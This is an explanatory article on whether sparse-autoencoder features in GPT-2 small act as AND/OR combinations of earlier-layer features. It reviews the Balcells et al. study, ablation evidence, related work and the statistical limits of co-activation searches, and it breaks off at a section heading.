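# Are later-layer features in language models AND and OR combinations of earlier ones?

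## What the claim says and what a reader needs to follow it

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like its much larger successors, it turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers (twelve in this case), and uses the final list to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how each layer's numbers produce the next layer's. One of their standard tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks the numbers at one layer into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Estonia or the word "panic". But researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so the SAEs don't show how one layer's features depend on those in the layer before.

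Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that some features in GPT-2 small are "quasi-boolean combinations" of features one layer earlier. AND and OR are basic operations of Boolean logic, which works with the values true and false. One of their examples is a feature for Estonia that fires almost only where two features of the preceding layer both fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This looks like an AND, but whether it is one depends on what a layer does, what a feature is, and how literally one takes "boolean".

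### What happens inside a layer

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector passes through every layer, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

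Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and nearly all current language models, has two blocks. If $h$ is the residual stream at the start of the layer, then, in the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified,

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "bank" can take in something from an earlier "river". The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone:

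$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ and the constants $b_1$ form a large number of weighted sums of the entries of $h'$, one for each "neuron" of the block. The function $\sigma$ then bends each sum. In the original transformer $\sigma$ was ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero; GPT-2 has a smoother curve of much the same shape. Finally $W_2$ and $b_2$ turn the bent values into a vector that the block adds to the stream. (Both formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.)

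Because the stream is a running sum, whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer subtracts it. A feature in layer 5 may therefore be the same direction as a feature in layer 4, carried forward with no computation in between. If the model itself computes a gate, it has to do so in a nonlinear step, which in the MLP is $\sigma$. Without $\sigma$, the block would reduce to a single set of weighted sums, and a weighted sum has no threshold at which it switches on or off.

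### What an SAE feature is

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. An SAE instead learns directions in the activation space, each of which may combine many neurons or many entries of the residual stream.

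The SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

$W$ has one row for each feature, and $f$ is the list of activation values, one for each feature and none below zero. Suppose that a feature's row gives a weighted sum of 3.2 on some token, and that its bias in $b$ is −1. The feature then has the value 2.2. On another token the sum is 0.4, the total is −0.6, and ReLU returns zero, so the feature is off. (Bricken's team subtract a second bias from $x$ before the encoder, which comes to the same formula once one folds the two biases into $b$.)

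The decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length one, and $b_d$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activation values. The penalty pushes most activation values to zero, and its weight relative to the squared difference determines how many features are active on a typical token. The dictionary usually contains far more directions than the space has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a block of 512 neurons, and the GPT-2 study used 24,576 features at each layer.

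A feature here is one direction $d_i$ together with its activation value $f_i$ on each token. An upstream feature is in an earlier layer, and a downstream feature is in a later layer and may depend on it. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the model's behaviour connected with that concept. SAE training doesn't guarantee a causal effect, because neither term of the objective depends on whether the model uses a direction. Bricken's team raise this issue when they ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take no side, but they found similar features in different models and read that as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single network.

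### Truth tables, and why the rule is only "quasi"

A boolean function of two inputs is fully specified by four cases. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the three functions that matter here are these:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three columns agree in the top row, where both inputs are off. SAE features are off on most tokens, so most tokens fall in that row and can't be used to distinguish the functions. AND and OR differ only when exactly one input is on, while OR and XOR ("exclusive or") differ only when both are on.

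XOR also differs from AND and OR in that no weighted sum with a cut-off can compute it. For AND and OR, the sum can be A + B, with the output switching on at a total of 2 for AND or 1 for OR. For XOR, the output must be off when both inputs are off, so the cut-off $t$ must be above zero. It must be on for A alone and for B alone, so each weight must be at least $t$. Both inputs together then give at least $2t$, which is above the cut-off, so the output is on when it should be off. A network needs at least one more nonlinear step to compute XOR. AND and OR are close to ordinary addition, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell whether a given feature is a gate.

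The truth table has only zeros and ones, but SAE features can take any value from zero upwards, so filling in the table requires deciding what counts as "on". Balcells and colleagues call a feature active on a token if its value is at least 20% of its maximum in their data. They chose a relative cutoff because the maximum varies widely between features, so one feature might never reach a fixed cutoff that another almost always exceeds.

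Any such cut will produce exceptions. If two upstream features, A and B, both peak at 10, and a downstream feature, C, peaks at 8, then A and B count as on from 2.0 and C from 1.6. A token with A at 9, B at 8 and C at 7 fits an AND. On another token, A is 2.1, B is 2.3 and C is 0.9. Both inputs are on and the output is off, which breaks the rule, although C may just have shrunk along with its inputs and fallen below its own threshold. On a third token, A is 1.9, B is 9 and C is 2, which breaks the rule because C is on while A is off. "Quasi-boolean" therefore means that the logical rule has to hold on nearly all tokens once the graded values are cut into on and off.

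Reducing a feature to on or off also loses the information that its strength carries about the layer. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observed that many SAE features make sense only at high activation, and they trained SAEs whose features can only be zero or one. The features became easier to interpret, but the rebuilt activations were less accurate, and more of the features fired extremely often with no discernible meaning. After an adjustment for how often features fire, the ordinary graded SAEs scored slightly better on interpretability. A boolean rule is therefore at best a summary of the strong activations.

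### The same idea in vision networks

The idea that networks build detectors by logic from simpler detectors comes from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They also found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and facing right, which later neurons join into a single detector for either, a pattern they called "unioning over cases". The two pathways inhibit each other, so the join resembles XOR as well as OR. *Zoom In* states that some circuits in the network implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features, but presents its wider claims about networks as speculative. A neuron in InceptionV1 is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, followed by ReLU,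 so researchers can read the connecting weights directly. That advantage is missing in GPT-2, where an attention block, an MLP block and the second SAE's encoder lie between SAE features in neighbouring layers. Even in InceptionV1, positive weights from wheels and windows fit a plain sum as well as they fit an AND.

### Three claims of different strength

The sentence "this feature is the AND of those two" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

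The weakest claim is statistical. Over a large body of text, the pattern of which features are active on each token matches a column of the truth table. One can check this by counting, without intervening on the model. For the Estonia feature, it means that the feature fires exactly when both upstream features fire. This doesn't show that the upstream features cause it to fire. The word "Estonia" in the text might activate all three features by separate routes, and the pattern would then hold even though the two upstream features contributed nothing. Balcells and colleagues grant that two correlated features could in principle fire through unrelated mechanisms, though they think it more plausible that the upstream feature is responsible.

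A stronger claim is that the upstream features cause the downstream one in the pattern of the gate. This is a claim about what would happen if someone changed a value inside the model. When both inputs are on, switching off either one turns off the output of an AND gate, but the output of an OR gate stays on until both are off. An upstream feature can also be a cause without being part of a gate. If the downstream value is a weighted sum, each input adds its own share regardless of the other, and removing one lowers the total by that share. Showing that an upstream feature has an effect therefore establishes that it is a cause, but not that it acts as part of a gate.

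The strongest claim is that the model's computation is in general built from such gates. Whether this is true depends on what proportion of the model's features are gates. A dozen confirmed gates among the 24,576 features of a layer would establish the causal claim for those dozen but would barely support the general one, since the remaining features might be copies, sums or something with no short description. The GPT-2 study makes a weaker claim. It refers to "some features" and to connections "resembling" gates, and suggests that the examples may help explain how models compute features.

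### Why the answer matters

Researchers currently tend to interpret an SAE feature through its label, a short description of what it fires on. A person, or more often another language model, writes the label after looking at the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. These labels can be wrong. In the GPT-2 study, one feature was labeled "words related to padding or cushioning" but fired on the words "pad" and "pads". Even an accurate label describes only when a feature fires, not what the model computed it from.

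If gates were common, a late feature would have a short formula over earlier ones. Any of 24,576 upstream features could in principle feed a given downstream feature, but a two-input gate would depend on only two. The formula would also be easy to refute, since it predicts the output in each of four cases. One could then substitute formulas into one another, layer by layer, until features near the beginning of the model explained a feature near the end. But a two-input gate at each of the eleven steps between GPT-2 small's twelve layers leads back to as many as 2,048 features, so the combined formula would be readable only if most links were copies or the same inputs kept recurring. Errors would also accumulate. If a rule held 99% of the time at each step and errors were independent, it would hold across all eleven steps about 90% of the time.

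The difference between a gate and a sum matters to anyone who edits a model by changing several features at once, because the separate effects of an AND gate's two inputs do not add up to their joint effect. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines when effects can be summed. A mistaken formula would also fail predictably. If the Estonia feature is really a thresholded sum of graded inputs, a very strong signal from one upstream feature can switch it on while the other is inactive, and the AND formula will be wrong on just those tokens.

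## How the GPT-2 study found gate-like features

The phrase "quasi-boolean combinations" comes from a small project that Balcells and colleagues ran in the summer of 2024 and posted as a paper that October. Four of the five worked on it in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, under the fifth, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research. They wanted to map which features in neighbouring layers behave most like each feature in GPT-2 small, and found patterns resembling AND and OR without looking for gates in particular. Earlier work had traced causal links among the features active on a single prompt. Doing this for every pair of features in the model would have taken a lot of compute, so they used a search that their short summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes as "purely based on statistical correlations".

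### The dictionaries and the text

The team used twelve SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream and described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The stream has 768 dimensions, and each SAE has 32 times as many features, or 24,576 per layer. On an average token, about 12 features are active in layer 0 and about 71 in layer 9. When Bloom replaced the stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Between a sixth and a fifth of the features in layers 0 to 2 never fired, whereas all of them did from layer 6 onwards.

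According to Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, the layer 0 SAE reads the stream just before the first attention block. The layer 1 SAE reads it after one attention block and one MLP block, and so on. The last SAE, for layer 11, reads the stream before the final attention and MLP blocks, so the study doesn't cover what those blocks do.

GPT-2's twelve layers form eleven adjacent pairs. For each, any of 24,576 upstream features can be paired with any of 24,576 downstream ones, giving about 6.6 billion combinations in total (the paper rounds this to 6 billion). Balcells and colleagues scored them all on 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Storing every activation would have required keeping about three trillion numbers, so they processed the text in batches and kept only running counts and sums.

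Even in ten million tokens, most features are rare and most pairs of features are rarely active together. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of the pairs were active together on ten tokens or fewer. The researchers warn that a score based on so few shared tokens might be spurious. As a check, they recomputed one of their measures on 100 million tokens, and the scores changed by 0.00019 on average, which they considered negligible. But that average includes a huge number of scores close to zero, so it is weak evidence about the few very high scores that the gates depend on.

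### Four ways to score a pair

The study uses four similarity measures. Write $u_t$ and $d_t$ for the activation values of an upstream and a downstream feature on token $t$, and $\bar u$ and $\bar d$ for their averages over all tokens. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(d_t - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (d_t - \bar d)^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the downstream value rises and falls in exact proportion to the upstream value, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

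The other three measures ignore the strength of an activation. They only need to know whether a feature is on, which in this study means at 20% or more of its own maximum (the authors took the maxima from a sample of 17.5 million tokens). Let $n_u$ be the number of tokens on which the upstream feature is on, $n_d$ the number for the downstream feature, and $n_{ud}$ the number on which both are on. Then

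$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u + n_d - n_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}.$$

Suppose the upstream feature is on for 2,000 tokens, the downstream feature for 500, and both for 499. Necessity is 499/500, or 0.998, because the downstream feature hardly ever fires without the upstream one. Sufficiency is 499/2,000, about 0.25, because the upstream feature also fires on 1,501 tokens where the downstream one is off. Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both are on divided by the number where at least one is on, is also about 0.25. Necessity and sufficiency are useful for logic because, unlike Pearson correlation and Jaccard similarity, they change when the two features are swapped. A necessity close to 1 approximates the statement "if the downstream feature is on, the upstream feature is on", and a sufficiency close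 to 1 approximates the reverse.

### From pairs to gates

Balcells and colleagues searched for AND candidates by looking for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours of very high necessity, 0.999 or more in their main examples. Each neighbour is then missing on at most 0.1% of the downstream feature's firings, so both are present on at least 99.8% of them, even if the two are never missing on the same token. With ten neighbours that minimum would drop to 99%, and they note that the accuracy of such rules falls quickly as neighbours are added. For OR they ran the same search with sufficiency, so the downstream feature almost always fires when either neighbour does. Neither search is enough to establish a gate, because each shows an implication in only one direction and a gate requires both.

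The paper gives eight examples from the two searches, each with two inputs. The descriptions below are shortened versions of the labels that a language model, GPT-3.5, had written for the features.

| Gate | Upstream features | Downstream feature | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | places in the Baltic region; place names, especially Estonian, and people in legal matters | Estonia | 1 to 2 |
| AND | animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" with something attached | lamb | 1 to 2 |
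| AND | episode numbers; references to specific episodes | episodes of a TV series | 1 to 2 |
| AND | redesigning or altering; construction and refurbishment | renovation of buildings | 0 to 1 |
| OR | entities with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium, Half-Life | the term "Life" | 0 to 1 |
| OR | current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | the word "currently" | 1 to 2 |
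| OR | internet browsers; web browsers and browsing | web browsers | 0 to 1 |
| OR | legal or financial terms for seeking something; the word "sought" | seeking or looking for something | 3 to 4 |

The Estonia, lamb, "Life" and "currently" examples passed the 0.999 cutoff. The other four come from a comparison of the measures, for which the paper gives no figure.

The strictness of the 0.999 threshold depends on how often a feature fires. Neuronpedia lists the Estonia feature as active on 0.010% of tokens and the lamb feature on 0.006%, which would be about 1,000 and 600 tokens in a sample of 10 million. These counts are rough because Neuronpedia uses a different body of text and its own counting rule. But a feature that fires fewer than 1,000 times can reach a necessity of 0.999 only if it has no exceptions. So the regularity behind these examples is close to perfect, though it was measured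 on fairly few tokens.

Neuronpedia's data suggest that the Estonia example is less tidy than its labels imply. The Baltic feature is active on 0.009% of tokens, about as often as the Estonia feature. If the two fire on nearly the same tokens, the Baltic feature alone would predict the Estonia feature almost as well as both inputs together. The other input is about five times as common, at 0.052%, and may not be a place-name feature. The tokens whose prediction it raises most, according to Neuronpedia, are mostly ends of words, such as "pecially", "chnology" and "senal". The lamb feature raises the prediction of " lamb" but also of "asting" and "asted", as in "lambasted", so it probably has as much to do with a string of letters as with an animal.

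The labels in the "currently" example cannot all be right. An OR feature should fire at least as widely as either of its inputs, but both upstream labels describe something broader than the one word in the downstream label. Either the upstream features fire strongly only on "currently" and similar words, or the downstream feature fires more widely than its label suggests. The labels in the "sought" example fit an OR better, since a feature for seeking in general could plausibly include both a set of legal and financial terms and one past-tense form.

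Balcells and colleagues also ran the two-neighbour search with Pearson and Jaccard in place of necessity and sufficiency, and found the results harder to interpret. In one Jaccard example, the two earlier features are for names of political parties, especially the Republican Party, and for events that may include the word "party", while the downstream feature is for the Communist Party. They judged interpretability by reading the labels, without a quantitative measure. They have a good theoretical reason to prefer necessity and sufficiency, which are the measures that approximate implications, but the comparison relies on a handful of cases and on labels that are sometimes wrong.

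### Gates near the bottom of the model

Every example in the table comes from the early layers. Three are from the step between layers 0 and 1, four from the step between layers 1 and 2, and one from the step between layers 3 and 4. None are from the other eight steps, which include all seven between layers 4 and 11. The examples the authors found with Pearson and Jaccard are all from the step between layers 0 and 1. The paper doesn't report how many features met the criterion at each layer, so it is unclear whether gate-like patterns become rare in later layers or the authors picked the examples that were easiest to read.

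The examples that start from layer 0 are a special case. At that point the stream at a given position contains only a vector for the token, $E$, plus a vector for its position in the text, $P$. An SAE feature there has the value

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w \cdot (E_{\text{token}} + P_{\text{position}}) + b\big),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the feature's encoder row and bias. Attention hasn't yet moved anything between positions, so the surrounding words can't have any influence on $f$. The label "MetLife Stadium" may be a fair description of the passages in which a layer-0 feature fired, but the feature cannot respond to the stadium. It can respond only to the piece of the word at its own position.

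A layer-0 feature is therefore roughly a list of tokens, with some dependence on position. AND selects the tokens on both lists, and OR selects those on at least one. The OR gate in the "Life" example appears to join two tokens for the same word, which is useful to a model but much simpler than combining two concepts. GPT-2 has one token for "Life" with a space before it and another for "Life" without the space, as in "MetLife" and "Half-Life". One of the two upstream features most strongly raises the token with the space, according to Neuronpedia, and the other feature's label includes two cases without it.

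If the two lists in such a case have no token in common, the two upstream features can never be on together. The bottom row of the truth table is then empty, so OR and XOR give the same output on every possible token. The Estonia, lamb, episode and "currently" examples start from layer 1, after one attention block, so context may affect them. Only the "sought" example starts from a higher layer.

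### Copies, new features and specialisation

Gates take up less than half a page of the main text, and much of the paper is about which features persist from layer to layer. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through if some feature in the next layer has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with it. To choose this threshold, they started at 0.5, judged from the labels whether random pairs of features with about that correlation meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down accordingly. A feature for "panic" passes through from layer 0 to layer 6, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step.

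A feature without such a counterpart in the next layer "disappears", and one without a counterpart in the previous layer "appears". More than half of the features at each layer appear or disappear, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Gates would explain the features that appear, since copied features need no explanation. The later layers have the most new features but provide no examples of gates, which makes a general claim about gates harder to support.

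A feature might also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to capture it. To check this, the researchers looked at the part of that layer's stream that the SAE could not rebuild, and measured how much of it lay along the old feature's direction. They found no sign of the missing features there and suggest that these may have split or merged with others. Two features could merge through an OR, but this check doesn't show what replaced the old ones.

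They also grouped the features into communities, whose members tend to fire together across several layers, and in some of these they found what they call specialisation. In one community, a layer-2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a layer-4 feature responds to evidence in court. In another, a layer-5 feature for "special" in various contexts leads to a layer-7 feature for the "Special" in a law-enforcement official's title. The study found no upstream feature for the legal setting, which the court feature would need if it were "evidence" AND "legal setting". The study may have been unable to detect one, because all four measures compare features on the same token. The words that make a text legal are usually at other positions, and attention would have to fetch the information from there. The authors say they have no theory of how specialisation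 comes about.

### The ablation check

To test how well the scores track causal effects, Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the model. They ran a batch of text through it and recorded the downstream features. Then they ran the same text again, but passed the stream at layer $k$ through that layer's SAE, set one feature to zero, rebuilt the stream from the remaining features, and ran the next layer on the result. They measured the effect of the ablation as the average change in a downstream feature's activation, ignoring sign. Because an SAE never rebuilds the stream exactly, they also added back the part it had missed. Otherwise, the SAE's errors would have changed the downstream features too.

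The researchers could ablate only one feature per run, so they could not test billions of pairs. For each measure, they split the scores into ten equal bins (0.1 to 0.2, for instance) and drew ten random feature pairs per bin from each of the eleven layer pairs, about 1,100 feature pairs per measure. The average effect rose with the score for all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard. They conclude that the measures are at least weak indicators of causal effect, and that the links in their map are often, but not always, causal.

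This evidence makes it less likely that the map is a collection of coincidences, but it is weaker evidence for the gates in particular. Pairs with very high scores include many pass-through features, and removing a direction from the residual stream will shrink a copy of that direction one layer later even if the blocks in between have computed nothing. The effects are also measured in raw activation units, and the maximum activation varies widely between features, so a few features with large values could dominate an average.

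The paper reports no ablation of the Estonia feature's inputs. It also doesn't report testing any other listed gate by switching off each input separately, then both together, and comparing the three results. The team avoided ablating two features at once because the interventions might interfere with each other. They note that if either of two upstream features can keep a downstream feature on, removing just one has no visible effect, so both look irrelevant. An OR gate has this structure, so single-feature ablation would tend to miss the OR gates that the sufficiency search is meant to find.

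### Whether the pattern holds in larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the search for AND and OR patterns on a larger model. Some other work compares features across layers for a different purpose. *Mechanistic Permutability*, for example, introduces a way to match features between layers of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, by comparing the parameters of their SAEs. This tracks how a feature persists across layers rather than how earlier features combine into later ones.

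The closest thing to a follow-up is by Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for groups of three: a feature in the stream before a layer, a feature in the output of that layer's MLP block, and a feature in the stream afterwards that the other two predict jointly. Call them $s$, $u$ and $t$, and let $z$ be the activation value of $t$. They ranked the triples by the score

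$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,u]$ is the average of $z$ on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active, $\mathrm{std}(z)$ is its standard deviation, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out. If the shifts in $z$ that go with $s$ and with $u$ simply add up, the score is zero. For rare features, an AND would make it positive and an OR negative.

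They then removed $u$ from the MLP's output on tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, and called the effect strong if $t$ changed by at least two standard deviations. In Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, 38,125 of 262,735 triples (14.5%) showed a strong effect. In the much larger Gemma-3-4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, and 12,139 showed a strong effect. Copying is an unlikely explanation for many of these triples, because neither $s$ nor $u$ points in nearly the same direction as $t$. Both had a cosine similarity with $t$ below 0.7 in 88.0% of the strong triples in Pythia and 53.6% in Gemma.

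So at least one larger model has many downstream features that depend on an MLP contribution when an earlier feature is present. The experiment doesn't establish whether any of them are gates, because Droste and colleagues removed only $u$ when they measured the effect on $t$, and only where both inputs were on. Under those conditions, an AND and a weighted sum can both produce a large drop. In a smaller experiment on Pythia, they removed $s$ and found that $u$ changed by two standard deviations or more in 3,765 of the 4,096 pairs they tested. It is therefore also possible that $s$ produces $u$ and $u$ produces $t$, with no gate involved.

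## What co-activation counts can and cannot show

The search that found the Estonia and lamb examples compares one upstream feature with one downstream feature at a time. An AND or OR rule involves three features, so the search tests only part of the rule.

### The missing half of each rule

Take some invented numbers. In 10 million tokens, upstream feature A is on for 2,000, upstream feature B for 1,500, and both together for 900. A downstream feature D is on for 400 tokens, all of them among those 900. Since A and B are both on whenever D is, each has a necessity of 100%, the best score possible. The truth table looks much less like an AND:

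| A | B | Tokens | D on | Share with D on | Share for a true AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 9,997,400 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| on | off | 1,100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| off | on | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| on | on | 900 | 400 | 44% | 100% |

High necessity for A and B proves only that D fires inside their overlap. An AND gate must also fire on nearly all of the overlap, and this D fires on less than half. Writing $n_{AB}$ for the number of tokens with A and B both on, and so forth, an AND needs

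$$\frac{n_{ABD}}{n_D} \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n_{ABD}}{n_{AB}} \approx 1.$$

The two necessity scores are enough to check the first condition. The second requires $n_{AB}$, which counts two features of the same layer, whereas Balcells and colleagues counted pairs from neighbouring layers. Their sufficiency scores do give a lower limit on the share of the overlap between A and B where D fires. In the example, B's sufficiency is 400/1,500, or 27%, and the overlap can't be larger than B's 1,500 tokens, so D must fire on at least 27% of it. For this limit to be close to 100%, one upstream feature would need both sufficiency and necessity near 1. That feature would then fire on almost the same tokens as D, so the pairwise scores can confirm the second condition only when the other input, and therefore a gate, is unnecessary.

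The OR search has the opposite gap. Suppose A is on for 300 tokens, B for 200 and both for 50, so at least one is on for 450. If D is on for 5,000 tokens, including all 450, both sufficiencies are 100%, but 91% of D's firings happen with A and B off. For example, A might respond to sedans, B to hatchbacks and D to vehicles of every kind. To count as an OR, D must also fire almost only when A or B does.

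The truth table can hide this failure. D is on for 4,550 of the 9,999,550 tokens where both inputs are off, or 0.05%, which looks like the zero that an OR requires. Those 4,550 tokens have to be measured as a share of D's firings instead. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the failure either, since the OR rule is right on 99.95% of tokens here and the failed AND above is right on 99.995%.

The study considered only downstream features with exactly two high-scoring neighbours, which gives some protection against misleading matches. A feature for all vehicles would probably have dozens of upstream features that imply it, so the search would skip it. But the number of neighbours depends on the cutoff. If D needs A, B and a third feature C, and a few noisy tokens lower C's necessity to 0.998, C falls below a cutoff of 0.999. The search then classifies D as an AND of A and B, even though D also needs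 C.

### Nested categories and near-duplicates

Nested categories produce high necessity whatever the model computes. A feature that fires on mentions of Estonia will fire where features for Baltic places and European countries also fire, because Estonia is both. But those two features also fire together on Latvia and Lithuania, where the Estonia feature does not, so the second AND condition would fail.

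Near-duplicate features are harder to detect. Suppose A and B are each on for 1,000 tokens, 990 of them shared, and D is on for 980 of the shared tokens and no others. D meets both conditions for an AND almost perfectly, since it is on only when A and B are both on, and it is on for 99% of those tokens. But D is also on for 98% of A's tokens, so B adds almost nothing to a prediction of D based on A alone.

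Data miners have long had the same problem with rules such as "customers who buy X and Y also buy Z". Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call a rule superfluous if it doesn't significantly improve on a simpler rule it contains. They warn that such rules are common, because a rule inherits whatever dependency its simpler versions have. For example, if a group of genes causes a disease, a search will also return many rules that add an unrelated gene to that group.

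The remedy they describe is to compare the rule with each simpler one. For example, among the tokens where A is on, is D on more often when B is also on? Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if B made no difference. For the near-duplicates above, that probability is below one in $10^{18}$, because D is off on all ten tokens where A is on without B. Yet adding B only raises the share of tokens with D on from 98% to 99%. Statistical significance is easy to reach with counts like these, so the size of the gain matters more. In the first example, adding B raises the share from 20% to 44%, which is a large gain, but the rule still fails more than half the time. A convincing AND needs both a large gain over either input alone and a final share near 100%.

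AND and OR differ only when exactly one input feature is on, which also rarely happens with near-duplicates. Other features almost never fire together. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, partly in the same GPT-2 SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used, and found Jaccard similarities below 0.001. OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are on, so no realistic amount of text would distinguish them for two such features.

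### How many firings are enough

Suppose D has fired $n$ times and A was on every time. A's true exception rate $p$, the share of D's firings on which A is off in the long run, may still be above zero. If the firings are independent, the chance of seeing no exception is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the exception rate is therefore about $3/n$. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples above 30, with the warning that observing no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment causes none.

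A perfect record over 100 firings supports a necessity of only about 97%. Supporting 99.9% takes about 3,000 firings. The Estonia feature's estimated 1,000 firings would support 99.7%, and the lamb feature's estimated 600 would support 99.5%. The study's figure of 99.9% describes its sample, and the long-run figure could be somewhat lower.

A fixed cutoff also treats rare and common features unequally. Hämäläinen (2014), in *Assessing the statistical significance of association rules*, noted that the usual thresholds on frequency and precision can accept spurious rules and reject significant ones. With a cutoff of 0.999, an upstream feature that is missing on one of a downstream feature's 500 firings fails, while one that is present on all 12 of another's firings passes. Yet the 95% upper bound on the exception rate is just under 1% in the first case and 22% in the second.

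Firings are also not fully independent. An article about Estonia mentions the country many times, often in similar sentences, so 1,000 firings from 200 articles carry less information than 1,000 firings from 1,000 separate articles. A cautious analyst could count articles instead of tokens, which would raise the bound here from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### Choosing among 302 million pairs

The $3/n$ bound assumes that someone chose A before looking at the data. A search instead picks the features that score best on the data. Each downstream feature has 24,576 upstream candidates, which form about 302 million pairs (24,576 × 24,575 / 2). Over all the downstream features of one layer, that makes 7.4 trillion possible two-input gates. In a smaller example from Hämäläinen and Webb, about 5,000 of 100,000 spurious patterns will pass a test at the 5% level.

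SAE features are rarely active, so coincidence between unrelated features is not the main danger. Even in layer 9, where about 71 features are active on an average token, a typical feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. The chance that an unrelated feature with that rate is active on all ten of a given set of tokens is below one in $10^{25}$. Rarity also avoids a problem with very common outcomes, which nearly any condition can appear to predict, even one that makes them less likely. Hämäläinen and Webb report that in Covtype, a standard benchmark dataset, the top 197 million rules by frequency and precision were negative dependencies of this kind.

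The larger risk comes from features that are related to D by topic or spelling, but less strictly than a gate requires. An upstream feature that is inactive on 0.5% of D's firings in the long run has about a 5% chance of being active on all 600 firings in a sample. If twenty such features exist, on average one of them will be active on all 600, and the search will select it for that reason.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. The 3 in the bound then becomes the logarithm of 20 times that number, which is 13.1 for 24,576 candidates and 22.5 for 302 million. The table shows the lowest necessity that a perfect record would then support:

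| Firings of D | Candidate chosen in advance | Best of 24,576 features | Best of 302 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 87.7% | 79.8% |
| 600 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Balcells and colleagues scored upstream features one by one, so the third column is closer to their method. The last column would apply to a search that scored pairs jointly. Both columns are pessimistic because Bonferroni's correction loses the most power when the tests are positively associated, as they would be for features that share a topic. A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of mistakes among the accepted results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies one such method, Model-X knockoffs, to SAE features.

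### How the threshold can turn a sum into a gate

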